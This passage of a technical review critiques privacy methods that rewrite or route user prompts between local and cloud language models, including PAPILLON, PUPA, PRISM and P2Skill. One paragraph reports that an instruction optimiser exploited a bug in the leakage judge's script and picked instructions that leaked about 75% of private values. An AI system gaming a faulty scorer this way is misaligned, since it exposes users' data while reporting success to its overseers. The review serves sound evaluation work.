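| Original prompt | I am Maria Keller and I earn 62,000 euros a year. Write a letter to Northfield Clinic disputing its bill of 1,480 euros, and tell me what share of my monthly pay the bill is. | No |
| New request | Write a formal letter from a patient to a clinic disputing a bill. Also explain how to work out what share of someone's monthly pay a bill is. | Yes |
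| Cloud model's answer | Dear Sir or Madam, I dispute your recent bill and ask for an itemised statement. Yours faithfully, [Your Name]. For the share, divide the bill by one twelfth of the yearly salary. | Yes |
| Final reply | Dear Northfield Clinic, I dispute your bill of 1,480 euros and ask for an itemised statement. Yours faithfully, Maria Keller. The bill is 28.6% of your monthly pay. | No |

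The new request contains no placeholders, so the provider can't tell how many values are missing or where they were. PAPILLON also doesn't need a map, because the local model has the original prompt when it writes the final reply. Maria gets her percentage this time if the local model divides correctly, but small models sometimes get division wrong.

The drawback is that the local model can change any part of the prompt, whereas a sanitiser with a map replaces only the private values. PAPILLON works only if a small model can describe the request in general terms without losing its point.

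Li and colleagues' definition of the task also allows a system to answer easy prompts locally and send nothing to the cloud model. PAPILLON is simpler and calls that model for every prompt.

### Scoring leakage and quality

For a new request *q′* and a list of private values *p*₁ to *p*ₙ from the original prompt, leakage is

Leak(*q′*, *p*₁…*p*ₙ) = (*J*(*q′*, *p*₁) + … + *J*(*q′*, *p*ₙ)) / *n*,

where *J* is 1 if an LLM judge finds the value in the request and 0 otherwise. The judge's instructions exempt the names of celebrities. Details that aren't on the list don't count, however revealing they are.

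Li and colleagues measure quality by comparing PAPILLON's reply with the answer the user originally got from ChatGPT or GPT-4. An LLM judge compares the two answers twice, once in each order, because LLM judges often favour whichever answer comes first. Each time, it assesses whether the first answer is at least as good as the second.

| PAPILLON's reply first: at least as good? | Target first: at least as good? | Quality score |
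|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |

The third row is a contradiction, since two answers can't each be worse than the other. Li and colleagues treat it as a tie, which makes the measure lenient. A judge that answered at random would give an average score of 75%.

The target response can also be poor, which makes it easy to match. One user asked for a cold-call script that included the name Demone Johnson and the company J's Courier Services. The user almost certainly meant Johnson to be the caller, but the target script opens by asking to speak to Mr Johnson.

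### How DSPy searches for better instructions

PAPILLON's results depend heavily on the instructions that the local model gets for its two jobs. Li and colleagues improved them with DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language model calls. Its optimiser, MIPRO v2, works roughly like this:

1. A language model proposes alternative instructions for both jobs.
2. The optimiser runs the whole pipeline with one combination on a small batch of training prompts and scores the results.
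3. It uses the scores so far to choose the next combination.
4. After 200 trials, it keeps the combination with the best score.

The score to maximise is

(quality − leakage + well-formedness) / 2,

where well-formedness is 1 if an LLM judge accepts the new request as a proper prompt, without any preamble. A good reply from a well-formed request that leaks nothing scores 1. If the request leaks one of Maria's four values, the score falls to 0.875. A good reply from a request that leaks everything scores 0.5, and so does a useless reply from a request that leaks nothing. The optimiser therefore has no reason to prefer the private failure to the public success, although many users would.

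The original instruction for the prompt creator was to write a prompt that "preserves user privacy". The optimised version for Llama-3.1-8B, a local model with 8 billion parameters, is a more specific instruction to abstract the details while keeping the essence of the request. The optimised instruction for the final reply is to "surprise the user with insightful perspectives" and aim for emotional resonance, which may have raised the judge's scores but doesn't suit a letter about a bill.

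An optimiser can also exploit errors in the scoring. In *P2Skill*, Ryu, Park and colleagues (2026) reran the published script with newer local models and found that it counts a leak only if the judge's reply begins with "yes". Many replies began by repeating the judge's instructions, so the script ignored their verdicts. For one model, the optimiser chose instructions under which the model had copied about 75% of the private values into the requests.

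### How Li and colleagues built PUPA

PUPA, the benchmark that Li and colleagues made for this task, contains 901 real prompts from WildChat. They started from the annotations by Mireshghallah and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to sort 5,000 WildChat conversations by context. From these they kept three contexts where people tend to state names and companies outright: job, visa and other applications; financial and corporate information; and quoted emails and messages. The rest of the work went as follows:

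1. GPT-4o-mini classified the rest of WildChat's million conversations in the same way.
2. Li and colleagues split the chosen conversations into single exchanges and dropped those that a model judged to depend on earlier messages.
3. GPT-4o-mini replaced the personal information in each prompt with a uniform mark.
4. A program compared the two versions to recover the hidden values. If that failed, a language model listed them.
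5. Li and colleagues removed duplicate values, and then any prompts without private values.

This left 237 prompts from the original annotations, which serve as the test set, and 664 new ones for optimising. The test prompts have about three private values each and average 1,450 characters. Nearly half concern finance or companies, while applications are the largest group in the optimising set.

Language models made all of these annotations, and they make mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini reclassified the conversations that GPT-4 had sorted, its F1 was 0.84 overall but only 0.48 for quoted emails and messages. Li and colleagues had not yet checked the lists of private values by hand, and they also warn that models tend to redact too much. Ryu and colleagues later found that the released data lists some of Presidio's placeholders as private values, and that 100 of their 600 test prompts repeat the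 text of prompts in the part of the data that PAPILLON's optimiser uses.

A larger problem is that the lists leave out some private information. The redaction instructions mention names, companies, places, addresses and social media links, but not salaries or illnesses. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one record in which the writer thanks a woman called Sara for agreeing to accommodate the writer's disabilities. The listed values are "Sara" and the abbreviated names of an organisation and its programme. A request that revealed the disabilities but hid those three values would have a leakage of zero.

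PUPA also contains only single exchanges, so it can't measure what a provider pieces together over a long conversation.

### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the cloud model. Its quality score was 88.2 with the original prompts and 77.2 with the redacted ones, so redaction made the answer worse than the target for about 26 more of the 237 prompts. This is the paper's main evidence against simple redaction.

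This result is weaker evidence against placeholders, because the redacted prompts replace every value with the same mark, so the values can't be restored. Some of the 11 points must come from letters with gaps. Numbered placeholders and a map would have filled those gaps, but Li and colleagues did not test that version. Redaction's zero leakage also follows from the method, because the same redaction step produced the list of private values.

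The table shows PAPILLON's scores with six local models, before and after optimising the instructions.

| Local model | Quality before | Quality after | Leakage before | Leakage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.2 | 58.0 | 27.8% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.3 | 60.9 | 23.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.8 | 79.3 | 30.9% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 85.5 | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 77.6 | 36.9% | 11.9% |
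| Mistral-Small (22B) | 85.3 | 85.3 | 30.3% | 27.4% |

The best pipeline, with Llama-3.1-8B, scored within three points of the unredacted prompts and leaked 7.5% of the private values. With about three values per prompt, that could mean one request in thirteen leaked all of its private values, or more than one in five leaked a single value.

The smallest models did badly on both measures. For Llama-3.2-1B, the optimiser improved the answers but increased leakage, a trade-off its scoring formula allows. A larger model wasn't necessarily safer. Mistral-Small wrote good replies but let through more than a quarter of the private values. It hid people's names more reliably than nationalities and company names, and hid private details less reliably when they were in a text to translate than when users described themselves.

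### The local model on its own

The local model could also answer the request itself, so that nothing is sent to the hosted model. The main results leave out this important alternative, but Li and colleagues report its score in a separate comparison of cloud models. Llama-3.1-8B alone scored 81.5, which is 4.3 points higher than GPT-4o-mini with redacted prompts and only 4 points lower than the full pipeline.

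The four-point gap amounts to nine or ten of the 237 prompts and could well be chance. The comparison probably also favours the pipeline, because the optimiser had tuned the pipeline's instructions to this kind of judge, while the local model apparently answered without such tuning. Before optimisation, adding the cloud model's answer made the replies worse, and the pipeline scored 71.8, almost ten points below the same local model alone.

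Li and colleagues also kept the same requests and tried other cloud models.

| Cloud model | Alone, with the original prompts | In PAPILLON with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.3 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.0 | 87.4 |

The cloud models differ by almost 27 points on their own but by less than 4 inside PAPILLON, so the local model seems to determine most of the quality. By this measure, the local model could have answered about four in five of these prompts alone without doing worse than the target, so most of the calls to the cloud model exposed something for little benefit. Ryu and colleagues' rerun on PUPA supports this, since all three of their local models preserved quality more often alone than inside PAPILLON.

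A cloud model should still help more with hard questions that need wide knowledge or long reasoning. PUPA has few of those and consists largely of letters, emails and business texts, which small models write well.

### How far people agreed with the judges

Li and colleagues checked the quality judge on 50 pairs of answers, one from Llama-3-8B and one from the original GPT model. Five or seven paid raters compared each pair. They agreed with the judge on 34 of the 50 pairs. The agreement rate was 70.8% when the judge had called Llama's answer worse and 65.4%, counting ties, when it had called Llama's answer at least as good.

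The researchers take this as general support for their measure, but the agreement is too weak to settle a 4-point difference. If the judge made errors at these rates for every system, a 4-point lead in its scores would correspond to a lead of about 1.4 points in the raters' opinion.

The leakage judge did better. Five raters looked at 50 of PAPILLON's requests, each with its list of private values and the judge's count of leaks, and the majority agreed with the count for 43. In five of the other seven, the judge had reported a leak that wasn't there, which is the safer mistake. Seeing the judge's count may have made the raters more likely to agree with it. Because they relied on the existing lists, the test did not cover leaks of private details missing from those lists.

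### Requests that miss the point

The prompt creator can make a request too general to get a useful answer. In one case, a user wanted to reword an email to a colleague, Sandy. The email said that the cheapest and quickest way to collect some equipment from Elenora was to send an Uber, because otherwise they would have to buy boxes and arrange a courier.

PAPILLON's request was for cost-effective ways to ship sensitive electronic equipment. The cloud model replied with a long guide to carriers, packaging and insurance. The local model then wrote an email to Sandy recommending FedEx or UPS, the opposite of what the user had said. Both leakage and quality were zero. A sanitiser with placeholders would have replaced two names and left the argument intact.

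Rewriting and translating are especially risky because the cloud model needs the text itself rather than a description of it. This may partly explain why PAPILLON did worse than Preempt in most of the translation tests by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues.

The local model also adds details the user didn't give. Its rewrite of the courier company's cold-call request specified a script of 30 seconds to a minute, though the user had set no length, and left out that the company delivers parcels. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, used GPT-4o-mini to check such rewrites and found that 9.2% of PAPILLON's contained sensitive details that weren't in the original prompt. An invented detail doesn't expose the user, but it can lead to an answer that doesn't fit the user's situation.

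### Tokens and money

PAPILLON's requests are an average of 194 tokens shorter than the original prompts, so Li and colleagues expected the method to save money. But the cloud model's answers were 136 tokens longer, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. The bill for all 237 test prompts rose by about 21%, from $0.063 to $0.076.

The hardware for the local model matters far more than that trivial sum. Li and colleagues ran their local models on an A100, a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on much less, but the user still has to wait while the local model writes a request, the cloud model answers it, and the local model writes a reply.

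### Better instructions and further training

PAPILLON and PUPA soon became a standard test for tools that improve programs made of several model calls. Ziems and colleagues trained the local model's weights as well as its instructions. They had the pipeline answer the same prompt twelve times, scored the results, and adjusted the model to make the better attempts more likely. With Llama-3.1-8B, a score combining quality and leakage rose from 76.2 to 83.9 when they improved either the weights or the instructions, and to 86.5 when they improved both. The last figure varied by about 5 points between runs, so the extra gain is uncertain. With Qwen3-8B, training the weights alone did best. Across three tasks, training the weights took an average of 18.7 hours on two high-end graphics cards, while MIPRO v2 took 1.4 hours on one.

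In GEPA, a newer optimiser, a language model reads records of the pipeline's runs, along with the separate scores for quality and leakage, and uses them to rewrite the instructions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised the combined score from 80.8 to 91.9 with Qwen3-8B and from 78.6 to 94.5 with GPT-4.1 Mini. However, every part of the pipeline ran on the same model, so in the GPT-4.1 Mini test the "trusted" model was a commercial cloud model that would have received every private value. The results show that instructions can improve a lot, but not how private a real installation would be.

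### Counting the people who fit

The lead author of PAPILLON has since worked on details that identify someone only in combination. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, collected 166 more prompts in which people reveal things about themselves, some without any name or other standard identifier. They then had a language model estimate *k*, the number of people who fit a request, by the same calculation as in the earlier example of the 61-year-old nurse. The privacy score is

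log₂(*k*) / log₂(400 million),

where 400 million is the population the program assumes when it has nothing better to go on. A group of 1,000 people scores 0.35 and a group of 100,000 scores 0.58.

Li, Yu and Hirschberg optimised PAPILLON's instructions for quality, well-formedness and this new score, but not for leakage. On PUPA's test set, with Llama-3.2-3B as the local model, quality rose from 54.2 to 67.4 and leakage fell from 29.1% to 11.0%. With Llama-3.1-8B, quality rose from 74.7 to 82.8, but leakage also rose, from 24.9% to 35.8%.

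The new score barely changed in either case. For the larger model, it ended at 94.4 out of 100, which corresponds to a typical group of about 130 million people, even though more than a third of the listed values had leaked. This is probably because, for many of the leaked names, the program can't estimate how many people match and uses the whole population instead. If so, the score could complement the leakage measure but not replace it.

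### Deciding which details the answer needs

Huang and colleagues kept the same two-model arrangement but changed what the local model should hide. A peanut allergy belongs in a request for hiking snacks and not in a request for a Python script. Their benchmark of 3,167 mostly synthetic prompts marks which details each task needs and which sensitive ones it doesn't. They used it to train a model with 3 billion parameters to write the requests. A request that reveals any unneeded detail gets a reward of −1. Any other request gets

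*ρ*^*α* · min(1, e^(1 − length/target length)),

where *ρ* is the share of needed details it keeps and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. The second factor penalises padding, so a request twice as long as the target keeps only 37% of its reward.

On general prompts, PAPILLON scored 4 to 9 points higher than the local model alone, for all three local models tested. On medical exam questions, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 47.3% to 59.0% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 60.7% to 49.2%. Qwen's requests kept 80.6% of the needed details, while Llama's kept only 61.7%. Llama had the full question when it wrote the final reply, but it may have relied on the cloud model's answer to a vaguer version. With the trained model writing the requests, Llama reached 66.7%, while GPT-4o scored 79.5% on the original questions.

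Hiding the unneeded details one by one did not reliably keep the person anonymous. In an LLM judge's assessment, the remaining clues could together identify someone in 50.8% of PAPILLON's requests and 39.6% of the trained model's requests.

Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, object to rewriting the whole prompt at once, because it can break the links between sentences and remove details that the user asked about. Their system splits the prompt into sentences, and a small trained program sends each one, unaltered, either to the local model or to the cloud model. The local model combines the answers. The reward for training is

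*G* − 5 · (leakage)²,

where *G* is 1 if the final reply is at least as good as the target and 0 otherwise. Leaking a tenth of the private values costs 0.05, and leaking half of them costs 1.25. The program therefore gains by leaking up to about 45% of the values if that turns a bad reply into a good one. Splitting the prompt also has a risk of its own, since a sentence such as "Is that normal at her age?" means little to a model that hasn't received the sentence before it.

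## Routing each request by its sensitivity: PRISM

PAPILLON rewrites every prompt and sends the rewritten version to the cloud model, but many prompts don't need this. A question about the capital of France contains nothing private, and a small local model can write many letters and emails by itself. PRISM, which Zhan and colleagues published at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, therefore chooses one of three routes for each prompt, and makes that choice on the user's device. The examples in the table come from the paper.

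| Route | Example | What the provider receives | Who writes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | A maths question about an inequality | The original prompt | The cloud model |
| Joint | A request to plan a six-day solo trip for $1,264 | The prompt with random details in place of the real ones | The local model, following an outline from the cloud model |
| Local | A question from someone diagnosed with bipolar disorder last year | Nothing | The local model |

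### Scoring the prompt

PRISM first runs a detector such as Presidio to find names, places, dates, amounts and similar details. Each type of detail has a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and the prompt's risk score is the sum of the weights:

*R*(*P*) = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₘ.

In one of Zhan and colleagues' examples, a user wants to visit New York in August with a friend called Alice, for six days and 3,481 euros. The weights of these five details range from 0.6 to 0.8 and add up to 3.4.

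PRISM uses a second rule to decide which details need protection. If the prompt contains a first-person word such as "I", or any person's name, PRISM flags every detail in it. Otherwise it flags none. PRISM therefore flags Tokyo in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo for three days" but not in "Which country is Tokyo located in?"

The rule takes little compute and handles both of those cases, but it can flag harmless prompts and miss sensitive ones. PRISM would treat "Where was Marie Curie born?" as private because it contains a person's name. It would flag nothing in "Is methotrexate safe for a 61-year-old nurse in Freiburg?", which has neither a person's name nor a first-person word.

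The score also depends more on how many details a prompt contains than on how serious they are. If a diagnosis had the maximum weight of 1 and "last year" had 0.6, the question about bipolar disorder would score 1.6. The solo trip, which mentions Barcelona, a length and a budget, would score 2.0 with the weights from the New York example. Yet Zhan and colleagues class the diagnosis as high risk and the trip as medium.

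### Choosing the route

A small classifier assigns each route a probability, using only the score and the flags, not the types of detail. PRISM takes the most probable route rather than drawing one at random, because a random draw could send a sensitive prompt to the cloud.

Training minimises

task loss + *λ* · *H*(*π*),

where *H*(*π*) is the entropy of the three probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and *λ* is 0.4. According to the appendix of Zhan and colleagues' preprint, the task loss measures how far the classifier departs from routes labelled in advance. The second term penalises indecision, so the classifier learns to favour one route clearly.

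A theorem in the same appendix assumes the opposite. Under this theorem, a large *λ* makes the three routes equally likely, so the choice of route reveals nothing about the prompt. That would follow if training rewarded entropy, but the formula penalises it, so a larger *λ* makes the choice more one-sided. Even nearly equal probabilities wouldn't hide anything, because PRISM always takes the most probable route.

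### Randomised response

On the joint route, PRISM replaces each flagged detail using randomised response, a method that reports the truth with a fixed probability and otherwise picks a false answer at random. If there are *K* possible answers, the true one survives with probability

*p* = e^ε / (e^ε + *K* − 1),

and the false ones share the remaining probability equally. The true answer is then exactly e^ε times as likely as any particular false one, which is the most that local differential privacy allows.

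PRISM applies this twice to each detail:

1. It splits the budget ε into ε₁ for the type and ε₂ for the value.
2. It randomises the type, so a person may stay a person or become a place or a date.
3. It randomises the value, using the list for whichever type came out of the second step.

The split depends on the weight *w* of the detail's type and on a setting *α* between 0 and 1:

ε₁ = ε · *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*) · *α*), and ε₂ = ε − ε₁.

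For a name with a weight of 0.8, the released code's defaults of ε = 2 and α = 0.5 give ε₁ = 2 · 0.8/0.9 = 1.78, which leaves 0.22 for ε₂. With 10 types and 50 values per type, the true type is kept about 40% of the time. When it is, the true value is kept about 2.5% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

| Weight | ε₁ (type) | ε₂ (value) | True type survives | True value survives, if the type did |
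|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0 | 45% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.78 | 0.22 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 18% | 7.2% |

Under the standard definition, a larger ε means less noise and so less protection, but Zhan and colleagues describe the larger share of the budget as more protection for the type. For a sensitive detail such as a name, the formula keeps the type fairly often and makes the value almost random (a blind guess among 50 values would be right 2% of the time). For a harmless detail, it scrambles the type more, which makes the prompt harder to understand where there is least to hide. The paper wrongly describes the reverse, with names losing their type and places keeping theirs.

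The mechanism protects exact values well. At any weight in the table, the provider receives the true type and value together only about 1% of the time. But the guarantee covers one detail at a time, and according to the appendix, the budgets add up if all the details in a prompt change. Five details at ε = 2 have a combined budget of 10, which allows a ratio of about 22,000.

Randomising the type seems to achieve much less. After noise is added, the New York prompt becomes a question about travelling to "Bibury Town in 2006 with my friend Monday" on a "fever, Mike trip". The words "my friend" still show that "Monday" stands for a person. An ordinary surrogate would always reveal the type, but it would hide the true name and the prompt would still make sense. The noise also wouldn't stop the linkage attack that Zhan and colleagues use to motivate it, because a detector of names and places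 doesn't flag "a black dog".

The main experiments apparently didn't use the formula's split. The appendix gives a total ε of 1, with 0.3 for the type and 0.7 for the value. The formula always gives the type a share at least as large as its weight, so weights of 0.6 to 0.8 can't produce a share of 0.3. With 10 types and ε₁ = 0.3, the true type is kept only 13% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

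### The outline and the final answer

The cloud model writes an outline of at most 100 tokens, which the paper calls a "semantic sketch", instead of answering the noisy prompt directly. Its instructions include examples of noisy prompts paired with suitable sketches. The sketch should leave out the altered details, and the model should not try to guess the real ones.

In PRISM, the local model receives the outline along with the original prompt, and writes the final answer with the real names and dates in it. PRISM keeps no map, which would be of little use because a good outline contains no false values to swap back. As with PAPILLON, the result depends on how well a small model writes, and that model may not copy every detail correctly.

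One of the sample prompts asks for a two-day itinerary for Tokyo. When noise replaces "Tokyo" with "Emma", the cloud model's sample outline suggests exploring the city, a museum or park, and casual dining. In a sample answer to the same prompt, based on a similarly vague outline, the local model recommends Shinjuku, the Meiji Shrine and the Edo-Tokyo Museum. The cloud model provides a sensible order for the day, but everything specific to Tokyo has to come from the local model.

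Noise can also make the outline misleading. One example of value noise on Zhan and colleagues' project page is replacing "HIV" with "Flu". If this happened when someone with HIV asked about secondary infections, the cloud model would outline advice for flu, and the local model would have to detect that it doesn't apply. The local model's instructions are to follow the outline unless critical details in the prompt require otherwise.

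The sample answers also have problems. In one, a user wants to dispute a $20 charge on a bank card. The local model replies as if it were the bank, writing that "we" have started a review and will apply a provisional credit if appropriate.

The noise leaves a lot of text unchanged. In a medical example, it replaces a woman's name, Emma, with "IBM", but the provider still receives her age (28), sex and symptoms.

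### The published results

Zhan and colleagues tested PRISM on 160 partly synthetic prompts, 40 each on travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge. The general-knowledge questions come from MT-Bench, a standard set for testing chatbots. The local models had between 1.1 and 3.8 billion parameters and ran on a laptop graphics card. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10.

The comparison includes two simpler ways of adding noise. "Uniform noise" alters every word or piece of a word, while "selective noise" alters only the details that a detector finds. Both send the altered prompt to the cloud model and have the local model refine the reply, without an outline.

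| Method | Quality (out of 10) | Time per prompt | Energy used by the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model only | 8.14 | 5.13 s | 296 J |
| PRISM | 6.88 | 7.92 s | 687 J |
| Selective noise | 5.94 | 21.22 s | 1,771 J |
| Uniform noise | 5.72 | 20.56 s | 1,708 J |
| Local model only | 5.09 | 17.84 s | 1,574 J |

PRISM scored 1.26 points lower than the cloud model and took about 50% longer. It was both better and much faster than the local model alone. The energy figures leave out the provider's data centre, so they measure the drain on a laptop battery rather than the total energy used.

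PRISM's figures are averages over eight pairings of a cloud model with a local one. Seven scored between 6.91 and 7.22. GPT-4o with TinyLlama, the smallest local model, scored 5.28, although the paper's text reports at least 6.9 for every pairing. TinyLlama scored 7.19 with Qwen3-235B, so its size can't fully explain the low score. GPT-4o also judged answers based partly on its own outlines, and LLM judges may favour their own style.

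Quality stayed fairly stable as Zhan and colleagues varied ε from 0.01, where the replacements are almost random, to 100, where nearly every detail survives. They interpret this as robustness. It could equally mean that the details made little difference to the outlines, or that few prompts took the joint route.

### What the averages hide

Of the 160 test prompts, 40 are general questions with nothing to protect, which PRISM can send straight to the cloud. If those 40 scored 8.14, the cloud model's overall average, the other 120 must have averaged about 6.46.

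A simpler router could send the general questions to the cloud and answer everything else locally. If each model scored its usual average, this router would get 5.85 for quality, almost the same as selective noise, without revealing anything from the three sensitive domains. It would take about 14.7 seconds per prompt. PRISM's advantage over this router is therefore about one point of quality and nearly seven seconds per prompt.

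That advantage is hard to interpret because the main tables report quality, time and energy but not the leakage rate or the share of prompts that took each route. Every private prompt that PRISM wrongly sends to the cloud unaltered probably raises the quality score and saves time and energy. A router that sent everything to the cloud would score 8.14 in 5.13 seconds and do best on all three measures.

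It is easy to count the prompts exposed to the cloud. *SWARM-LLM* (2026), which describes another system that divides work between local models and the cloud, reports the share of prompts that reach the cloud in their original form. It also calculates this share for sensitive prompts alone, but its test has only 10 of these and uses "safety" questions to represent them.

Ryu and colleagues later measured leakage by running PRISM's released code. They found that the router sent all 40 patient names in the medical prompts to the cloud, even though its training data had included those same prompts. The code's loader also dropped the sample answers meant for the local model and assigned examples to the wrong domains, so every local call on medical, banking and travel prompts failed until Ryu and colleagues corrected the loader. On the cloud route, the code returns a short outline as the final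 answer, so users with harmless questions may get less than the cloud model could have given them.

### Other routers from 2026

Sensitivity can also determine which provider gets a prompt. Langiu (2026), in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing*, describes a local model that shortens a prompt, splits it into smaller tasks and sends each task to one of four tiers:

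| Tier | Where the model runs | What it may receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free or untrusted services | Only fully sanitised text |
| 1 | Ordinary commercial services | Low-risk text |
| 2 | Data centres in a chosen jurisdiction, such as the EU | Text that has to stay under that jurisdiction's rules |
| 3 | The organisation's own or dedicated servers | The riskiest text |

This suits an organisation that trusts some providers more than others, because a contract or a data centre in the right country may protect a moderately sensitive document well enough. But Langiu's main test measures how well the local model removes secrets and doesn't assess its choice of tier.

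On 1,000 synthetic prompts, a local model with 7 billion parameters let through 420 of 3,250 secrets, or 12.9%. All 420 were cryptographic keys or network addresses in long server logs, where it missed 33.6%. It removed every personal secret, such as a National Insurance number. But in an earlier run on 40 prompts, with different hardware and software, the same model let through at least one secret in every prompt. Its perfect score on personal secrets may therefore be unreliable.

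A larger model did not always help. A 30-billion-parameter model missed 54.4% of the secrets in 50 of the hardest prompts, while a 70-billion-parameter model missed 1.2% in a similar test. Langiu recommends running a pattern-based detector first, since keys and network addresses have recognisable formats.

Shortening the prompts cut the cloud bill by 45%. In a small test with 40 prompts, an LLM judge preferred the answer to the shortened version 34 times and the answer to the original 4 times. Langiu argues from such results that saving tokens and protecting privacy are the same operation. The server logs are a counterexample, because a shortened prompt can still contain the key. In the earlier run, the local model had shortened long, messy prompts like these by more than half, far more than concise ones, yet only the logs leaked in the main test.

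Ryu and colleagues tested an even simpler router, built from the detection step of their own system, P2Skill. If the local model finds anything private in a prompt, it answers the prompt itself. Otherwise the router sends the original prompt to the cloud. On 600 real queries from PUPA, with the small model Gemma4, this router leaked 11.3% of the listed private values. P2Skill, which paraphrases private passages before sending them, leaked 15.6% and gave worse answers.

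The router leaks because the local model misses some private values, and each time it does, the router can send the whole prompt unaltered. With Gemma4, routing exposed private values for almost no improvement in the answers, which scored 8.68 out of 10, against 8.64 for Gemma4 alone. That difference could easily be chance. With the weaker Llama-3.2-3B, routing raised the score from 7.33 to 7.80 but leaked 19.7% of the values. Ryu and colleagues added this router after seeing their first test results, so the comparison is exploratory.

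### The route as a clue

A prompt's route can reveal something about the prompt. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Chen (2026) studied routers that choose between a cheap and an expensive model. Companies often send their staff's prompts through a gateway, a program that forwards them to the models. In at least six of the eleven gateways and similar systems Chen surveyed, the operator can record which model handled each person's request, even without storing the text.

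Chen ran routers that weren't designed to detect sensitive topics on 1.7 million real requests and found that their choices still revealed some of those topics. One router, RouteLLM, sent requests involving harassment or self-harm to the stronger model 19 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. Given 20 of RouteLLM's decisions for each of two people, one who often asked medical questions and one who never did, an observer could tell which was which 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This figure is tentative because the labels for medical questions failed Chen's quality check.

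PRISM's routes should reveal more because they depend directly on sensitivity. If a company ran PRISM for its staff and logged the routes, an administrator could see whose prompts stayed on the local model. The provider never sees those prompts, but it can recognise prompts sent by the joint route from phrases such as "my friend Monday" and infer that PRISM found something private in them.

Chen's most successful remedy adjusts the router so that sensitive requests reach the stronger model as often as other requests of the same length. It lowered accuracy on a standard benchmark by at most 0.2 points. The remedy wouldn't work for PRISM, because sending sensitive requests to the cloud as often as harmless ones would defeat the purpose of PRISM's router.

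## The systems compared on the same prompts

Developers usually test a sanitiser on prompts they chose and against competing systems they set up themselves, so leakage figures from different papers are hard to compare. Two studies from 2026 each ran many systems on the same prompts, mostly real ones from PUPA. Ryu and colleagues compared their own system, P2Skill, with six other methods and with local models working alone. Elmahallawy and colleagues compared Veil-Then-Reveal with 11 competing systems.

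### How P2Skill works

P2Skill gives a local model four written instructions, called skills, which it applies in order:

1. Split the prompt into separate tasks and flag each one that contains private information.
2. Label each task as solvable by the local model, too hard for it, in need of further splitting, or in need of no answer.
3. Rewrite flagged tasks without the private details before they go to the cloud model.
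4. Combine the answers into one reply, and put the specific names and numbers back from the original prompt.

Tasks without a flag go to the cloud unchanged. The local model answers a flagged task itself if it has labelled the task solvable. A pattern-based program also checks for email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings, and keeps a rewritten task on the device if it still contains one.

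In one test prompt, a user asks for the likely diagnosis of a 7-year-old girl called Mia who has pain, fatigue, indigestion and bloating. P2Skill removed her name and sent everything else, and the final reply, which suggested celiac disease, used her name again.

An AI assistant wrote the first versions of the instructions, and Claude Sonnet then revised some of them over several rounds. It received statistics about the failures but not the failed prompts, so that it would write general rules. The results depend heavily on the wording. Gemma4, one of the local models, leaked 15.6% of the private values in PUPA with its own instructions, 11.4% with those made for Qwen3.5, and 62.5% with those made for Llama3.2.

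### Results on 600 real prompts

Ryu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the cloud model and three local models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters each. They counted a private value as leaked if it appeared word for word in anything sent to the cloud. They measured quality with PAPILLON's pairwise comparison, but used GPT-4o's answer to the original prompt as the target. GPT-4o also judged the comparisons and separately rated each answer from 1 to 10.

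| Method | Local model | Leakage | Answers no worse than the cloud model's | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model, original prompt | None | 100% | – | 8.66 |
| Presidio | None | 46.4% | 52.8% | 7.63 |
| Presidio with GLiNER | None | 22.8% | 45.2% | 7.42 |
| PRISM | Gemma4 | 28.8% | 28.5% | 5.35 |
| PRISM | Qwen3.5 | 28.8% | 32.0% | 5.16 |
| PRISM | Llama3.2 | 28.8% | 26.2% | 5.43 |
| PAPILLON | Gemma4 | 78.8% | 87.0% | 8.61 |
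| PAPILLON | Qwen3.5 | 59.1% | 68.5% | 7.73 |
| PAPILLON | Llama3.2 | 26.3% | 24.2% | 5.45 |
| P2Skill | Gemma4 | 15.6% | 69.0% | 7.55 |
| P2Skill | Qwen3.5 | 27.3% | 68.2% | 7.15 |
| P2Skill | Llama3.2 | 28.3% | 60.2% | 7.10 |
| Local model alone | Gemma4 | 0% | 87.7% | 8.64 |
| Local model alone | Qwen3.5 | 0% | 84.3% | 7.97 |
| Local model alone | Llama3.2 | 0% | 65.7% | 7.33 |

P2Skill with Gemma4 leaked the least of the methods in the table that send text to the cloud. But Gemma4 on its own leaked nothing and gave better answers, and the same was true of the other two local models.

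PRISM leaked the same share with every local model because it chooses the route and adds the noise before the local model writes anything. It also failed outright on 20 to 23 of the prompts, most of which were too long for it.

P2Skill was less reliable on PRISM's own 160 test prompts. It leaked none of the 87 listed identifiers with Gemma4, 10.0% with Qwen3.5 and 66.3% with Llama3.2. Llama3.2 often failed to flag a patient's name or left the last four digits of a card number in its rewritten request. These figures leave out some leaks, because a customer's first name appears in 31 of the 40 banking prompts but the list of identifiers includes only seven of those names.

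### The prediction that failed

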